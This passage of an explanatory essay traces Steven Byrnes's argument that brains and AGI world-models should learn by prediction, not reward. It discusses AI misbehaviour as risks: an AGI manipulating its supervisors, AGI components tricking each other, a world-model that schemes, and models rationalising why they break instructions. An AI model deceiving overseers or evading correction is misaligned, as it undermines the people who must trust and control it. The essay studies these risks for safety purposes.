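The critic answered that rewards from inside the brain also work, provided they are "reasonable approximations" of an ideal learning signal, and may work better because they can come more often. On this view, the pleasure of getting an A+ would improve the child's understanding of report cards, because understanding them helps the child predict and earn future rewards. The critic saw reward as a way to estimate the ideal Bayesian update, the change in belief that the evidence justifies, and argued that such updates can only help if the brain computes them properly.

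The ghost game partly supports the critic, because the agent's perception is only slightly distorted when b is small compared with the real costs. But the critic's condition rules out by assumption the problem Byrnes was worried about. The child's pleasure is not evidence that the card shows an A+, so a brain that treated it as evidence would not be computing its update properly.

The critic's position is stronger where mistakes have consequences. Several of Alexander's readers argued that reward could train people to see lions, because the shock of seeing a lion is much smaller than the harm from missing one. Alexander replied with a case in which a mistake has no later consequences. He imagined checking the price of his Bitcoin every day and seeing either a green up arrow, which feels good, or a red down arrow, which feels bad. He never sells, so nothing corrects a misreading, yet he doesn't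 start seeing green arrows on bad days. In the ghost game, this is like removing the penalties for fleeing and for meeting a ghost. Only b is left, and the agent learns to read every image as pleasant.

Alexander also allowed that reward might shape vision only through broad principles, so that any change big enough to turn a red arrow green would make the rest of vision worse. Reward could then train vision without causing the delusions that Byrnes predicted.

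Byrnes also argued that an animal can't safely learn about its delusions the way an Atari agent does. An agent that wrongly believes it is safe falls into a snake pit and dies, then starts again with settings that make the mistake less likely, but an animal that dies can't try again. He asked for an example of a system that learns entirely from reward under an animal's conditions. It would have to start from random settings and learn as it goes, in a partly unknown world that could kill it and that didn't supply frequent, reliable rewards.

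The critic didn't offer one, and agreed that, unlike an animal, the Atari agent learns across many lives as well as within each one. This argument is about the harm an animal risks by learning from reward, not whether it can learn that way, since animals survive many mistakes and can learn from them. It still favours prediction, because an animal can correct a wrong prediction at the next glance, before it reaches the pit.

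The Atari agent shows that reward can train a visual system well, so Byrnes can't argue that reward always corrupts perception. He has the better argument when the reward depends on the system's own interpretation and nothing outside the system regularly corrects that interpretation.

### Where the two sides agreed

Byrnes and the critic disagreed less about the brain than about the theory. The critic wrote that there is "overwhelming evidence" that prediction trains the parts of sensory cortex that model the world. The critic attributed AlexNet's success to its size, arguing that a small network with a lot of data has to save its limited capacity for its task, so it does best when that task trains every layer. Larger networks with more general tasks, on this view, gain more from prediction. In the brain, the critic expected areas near the senses to benefit most from prediction and areas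 near the output to benefit more from reward, but saw these as parts of one general learning mechanism and found little evidence for separate learning algorithms.

Byrnes and the critic agreed less about whether people have an inborn liking for certain views, the idea that had made Byrnes withdraw his ocean example (it remains in the post). Byrnes argued that an animal in the wrong habitat can die without warning, so trial and error isn't a safe way for rabbits to learn to prefer sheltered vegetation or for beavers to learn to prefer tree-lined rivers. The critic doubted that people have an inborn taste for particular landscapes, but thought that other inborn reactions, such as a fear of heights, were likely.

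After these changes, Byrnes claims that the brain's low-level sensory areas learn by predicting their inputs, and that reward affects this learning only indirectly, for example by directing attention.

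## Why does the answer matter for AI safety?

Byrnes did not discuss AI in the post. He made the connection in other posts over the next few months, starting with *My AGI Threat Model* in March 2021, which describes the kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI) he expects people to build and how it could go wrong.

### The AI that Byrnes expects

The AGI Byrnes describes has three parts that learn. The world-model learns by prediction. The value function learns from reward to estimate how good a plan or situation is. The planner proposes plans, uses the world-model to predict where each would lead, and picks one that the value function rates highly. A fourth part, which programmers design, calculates the reward. Researchers call this kind of system model-based reinforcement learning.

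Byrnes thinks the human brain works roughly this way, and he points to MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, as a step in the same direction. He expects all three parts to keep learning while the AGI is in use. For example, if the AGI's goal is a better microscope and it works out that a smaller laser would make one possible, the value function has to start rating "invent a smaller laser" highly too.

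The planner's choices can only be as good as the forecasts it gets. Suppose (the example is not Byrnes's) that an AGI is choosing between two solar panel designs. The first has an 80% chance of working and would be worth 10 points if it did, so its expected value is 8. The second has a 10% chance of working and would be worth 30, so its expected value is 3. If reward had trained the world-model to make pleasant forecasts, the world-model might put the second design's chances at 50%. That design's expected value would then appear to be 15, and the AGI would build the wrong panel.

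An AGI with this fault would often fail at its tasks, so its builders would have reason to fix it even if they ignored safety. Byrnes's safety argument is broader. He thinks different parts of an AGI need different training signals, and that a single reward for the whole system would teach some parts the wrong thing.

### Ned and the spider

In *Reward Is Not Enough* (June 2021), Byrnes imagined a human brain redesigned so that one rule trains all of it. When something very bad happens, the rule changes connections throughout the brain to make that outcome less likely in similar situations. It uses backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how much each setting in a neural network contributed to a result.

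A man called Ned gets the new brain and goes camping in the outback. A scuttling noise wakes him, and he opens his eyes to see an enormous spider rushing at him. The rule makes him less keen on camping there again, as the designer intended. But it also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and makes his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider.

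Any of these changes would have spared Ned the fright. The rule can't distinguish the first from the others, because its only input is how bad the experience was. To separate them, the designer has to decide which parts of the brain the rule is allowed to change.

Byrnes thinks evolution gave different parts of the brain different signals. In his account, low-level sensory areas learn purely by prediction. The brainstem and the hypothalamus, which calculate rewards, learn little or nothing. If they learned to maximize a signal they also calculated, they could succeed just by raising it. The drawback is that the parts can conflict. Byrnes can know that a narrow footbridge is safe and still turn back, because his brainstem reacts as if it weren't.

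### Why Demski wanted a protected part

Byrnes credits the AI safety researcher Abram Demski with the idea of dividing a learning agent into an "instrumental" part, which reward trains, and an "epistemic" part, which reward must not train. Demski argued for this division in *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), where he asked how a system can use feedback to improve.

Demski reasoned that because a prediction error shows a system how to improve and a reward does not, the system has to learn to predict first, and then use its predictions to judge its actions. The predictive part has to be "incorruptible" because everything else depends on it.

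Demski found this unsatisfying. Processing power is limited, so a mind should concentrate on predicting things that matter, but what matters depends on its goals. But letting goals influence the predictive part risks corrupting it. He gave the example of early AI systems made of many small rules that paid each other for useful work. Some rules became parasites that earned money by activating useful rules without contributing anything. Demski also suspected that an agent devoted to its goals would see the protected part as a second agent with a different aim and want to get rid of it.

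Byrnes disagreed with this last point in *Reward Is Not Enough*. He wrote that if he could edit his own brain, he wouldn't make his visual system maximize the reward that trains his planning, because he wants accurate beliefs. An agent can value a part that doesn't share its goals, just as a person can value a chess program. But he accepted that the parts of an AGI might try to trick or hack each other.

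### Separate rewards for plans and words

Byrnes applied the same idea to what an AGI tells people. Suppose one part of an AGI is designing a better solar panel while another chooses what to say to its supervisors. If the same reward trains both parts, and the AGI ends up caring too much about the panel, it may choose its words partly to manipulate the supervisors into helping with it. Byrnes would therefore give the part that chooses words its own reward, for clear and honest communication only.

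Byrnes gives the example of a young songbird, in which no single reward would work well for two different parts of the brain. The part that controls the song should get more reward when the song sounds better. The part that decides how to spend the day should get more reward for practicing when the song sounds worse, because a bad singer needs more practice.

Byrnes admitted that he had no specific plan, and his proposal doesn't solve the hard problem of how to calculate a reward for honesty. In *My AGI Threat Model* he had noted that a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying can fit the same training history. If human judges give the reward, they can only penalize the lies they notice. A separate reward for honesty may therefore give the AI a motive to sound honest, even though it removes the motive to deceive in order to get a better panel.

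The planning part could also interfere with the part that chooses words. Byrnes thought interference would be unlikely early in training, because the planner would be too incompetent, and unnecessary late in training if the AGI had come to endorse its own design. He called the period in between "The Fraught Valley" and wanted to make it as short as possible.

### The disagreement with "Reward Is Enough"

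The title *Reward Is Not Enough* is a reply to *Reward Is Enough* (2021), in which David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximizing reward is enough to produce abilities such as perception and language. Byrnes complained that they did not separate two claims. One is that evolution, viewed as a process that rewards reproduction, produced these abilities, and he considered this trivially true. The other is that a single reward could train all of them within one lifetime, which he thought was false for brains and probably for AGI.

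Byrnes wrote that the paper had left him confused and that he wasn't sure he disagreed with it. Silver and his colleagues could answer that a system with a separately trained world-model is still a reinforcement learning system, just a more sophisticated one. Byrnes would accept that, so part of the dispute is about what to call such a system. The rest is the practical question of whether people building one should let the reward change every part of it.

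### A predictive model can still go wrong

By the end of June 2021, Byrnes was stating his view more bluntly. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, he answered the question in the original post's title with "No", again because the sensory areas are "not supposed to be deciding anything", though he added that he was oversimplifying.

Byrnes wanted to show that a world-model trained only on prediction errors would not take dangerous actions, such as seizing more computing power. One danger is self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a system reduces its errors by changing the world to match its predictions. Byrnes thought that most predictive learning avoids this because the answer is already fixed when the system makes its guess. GPT-3, for instance, learned to guess the next word in texts that people had already written.

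Byrnes also preferred backpropagation to trial and error. Suppose a system finds a way by chance to tamper with the computer memory that holds the right answers. Trial and error would keep and improve this method because it lowers the measured error. Backpropagation follows only the calculations that the programmers intended, so it would not systematically improve the tampering.

Even then, people can distort a predictive model by acting on its predictions. Byrnes imagined investors who secretly watch a model's predictions of share prices. They buy when it predicts a rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it predicts a fall. Its predictions of a fall are therefore wrong more often than its predictions of a rise, and the model gradually stops predicting falls.

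An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a share rises on 40% of days when the investors don't buy and on 90% of days when they do. They buy whenever the model puts the chance of a rise above 50%. Each day, the model moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards that day's outcome. If the estimate starts at the correct 40%, two rises in a row take it to 51%, and the investors start buying. The estimate then climbs towards 90%. From there it takes at least six falls to bring it back below 50%, and the chance of six in a row is one in a million.

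The model's new forecasts are accurate, because the share now does rise on 90% of days. But the model has learned that the share is strong, when investors are actually buying it because of the model's own prediction. Byrnes gave three remedies: leaving the model's predictions alone while it learns, not acting on them in ways that affect its data, or giving the model data on what people are doing so that it can learn the real cause. His AGI would mostly use the third, since its world-model can observe the planner's decisions.

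Byrnes argued that prediction gives a world-model no incentive to scheme, but a commenter on *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* replied that training might still produce a scheming model if that happened to be the simplest model that predicts well. Byrnes thought that a model unable to plan real-world actions would be simpler and predict equally well. The commenter suspected that the ability to plan comes almost automatically with the abilities that good prediction requires. Neither had a proof, and Byrnes called his view a low-confidence hunch.

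Byrnes called a safe world-model an "infinitesimal step" towards a safe AGI, and expected the AGI as a whole to be dangerously misaligned by default. The main danger in his design is the value function, which can learn to value the wrong things however accurate the world-model is, and the AGI could then use its understanding of people against them.

### How desires can still shape beliefs

Reward can also distort the world-model without training it, as Byrnes described in the post *Valence & Beliefs* (December 2023). Valence is his term for how appealing or unappealing a thought is to the brain. He still held that the brain's world-model learns by prediction, since people don't keep opening an empty wallet expecting to find it full of cash. But reward trains a person's decisions about what to look at, read and think about, and these decisions determine what the world-model learns from.

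Someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent can't simply decide to believe it. But they can search for news stories about violent socialists, read the top fifty, and avoid thinking about how they chose them. Predictive learning then shifts their world-model toward the belief. In principle, the world-model could correct for the biased search, just as it could correct for the investors in the stock example, but avoiding thoughts about the search keeps the person's attention away from the information needed to do so.

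The same thing can happen without any outside evidence. Byrnes wrote that a person looking for a way to open a coconut keeps the pleasant idea of the open coconut in mind while searching for steps that lead to it. A person looking for reasons their own design might fail has to keep an unpleasant idea in mind, so they tend to stop early. They end up with many reasons why the design will work and few why it won't, even if they judged each reason fairly.

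Scott Alexander gave a somewhat different explanation in his 2022 essay *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. He agreed that vision must be protected from reward, because otherwise people would learn not to recognize lions. But turning to check a yellowish blob that may be a lion is an action, and reward might teach people not to do it. He speculated that new kinds of task, such as doing taxes or thinking about politics, use both brain areas that reward trains and areas that it doesn't. If reward trained 5% of the machinery for a task, people could learn to avoid checking their taxes but still be unable to convince themselves that they had paid.

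Alexander later described visiting friends who sometimes left brownies on their kitchen counter. He was on a diet, and found himself glancing at the edge of the counter but not at the place where brownies were most likely to be. Byrnes's account can explain this without mixing reward learning into sensory processing, because reward only has to control where Alexander looks. Alexander's account also allows reward to affect how strongly a person updates on a fact they have already seen, and only that effect would violate the separation Byrnes proposed.

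Byrnes identified another influence that the separation would not stop. He thinks the brain treats valence as a sense, like sight or hunger, and uses it to sort things into categories. Someone who likes religion but dislikes Scientology may therefore feel that Scientology isn't really a religion. The world-model still learns by prediction, but its predictions include the person's own feelings.

Feedback limits these distortions. Few people deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. Mistaken political beliefs rarely harm the believer so directly. An AGI would likewise get quick, clear results on some tasks, while nobody could check its answers to other questions for years.

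### What AI developers do in practice

DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is close to the design Byrnes had in mind. Its world-model learns to reconstruct the system's inputs and to predict what comes next, including rewards. A separate network learns to choose actions by practising in sequences that the world-model generates, but this training doesn't change the world-model. With this method, DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples.

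Learning to predict reward is different from learning to get it. If DreamerV3 is about to fall into lava, its world-model reduces its error by predicting the loss of reward, and predicting a diamond would not help. But the loophole Byrnes found in people remains, because reward trains the agent's actions, and those actions determine which parts of the game the world-model learns from.

Developers usually train language models differently. A model first learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning then changes the same weights so that the model produces answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. The same network stores the model's knowledge of what is true and determines what it says, so no part is protected in Demski's sense. Developers often penalize the model for moving too far from the original, which limits the change but doesn't specifically protect the model's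 knowledge.

One measurable effect is on calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after learning to predict text, but much less so after later training. The later training included more than reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward.

Mehul Damani and colleagues examined reward more directly in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The usual reward for a factual question is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 30% chance of being right then does best to guess, and loses nothing by sounding certain. Damani and colleagues had models state a confidence, c, and subtracted a penalty:

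reward = y − (c − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.69 points on average if it claims 99% confidence, and 0.21 if it claims 30%. The team found that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, and that the new reward improved it without reducing accuracy. So training a model on reward doesn't have to make it overconfident, at least where someone can check the answers.

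Reward can also affect the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied models that had learned a behaviour from reward and then received instructions that conflicted with it. The models wrote plausible-sounding justifications for breaking the instructions. This resembles human motivated reasoning, but the written justifications don't show that reward had changed what the models represented as true.

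Byrnes guessed in *Valence & Beliefs* that AGI will have some motivated reasoning however its builders design it. He doubted that an AI could do innovative science at a human level unless it could use its full intelligence to choose what to think about and learn from, and its desires can influence its beliefs through those choices. He put GPT-4 among the AIs that can't choose this way. Later language models, which have learned from reward how to direct long chains of reasoning, are closer to being able to. Byrnes thought the problem might not matter much in the end, because a sufficiently intelligent AI would see the value of accurate beliefs and learn habits that correct for its own biases, as some people do.
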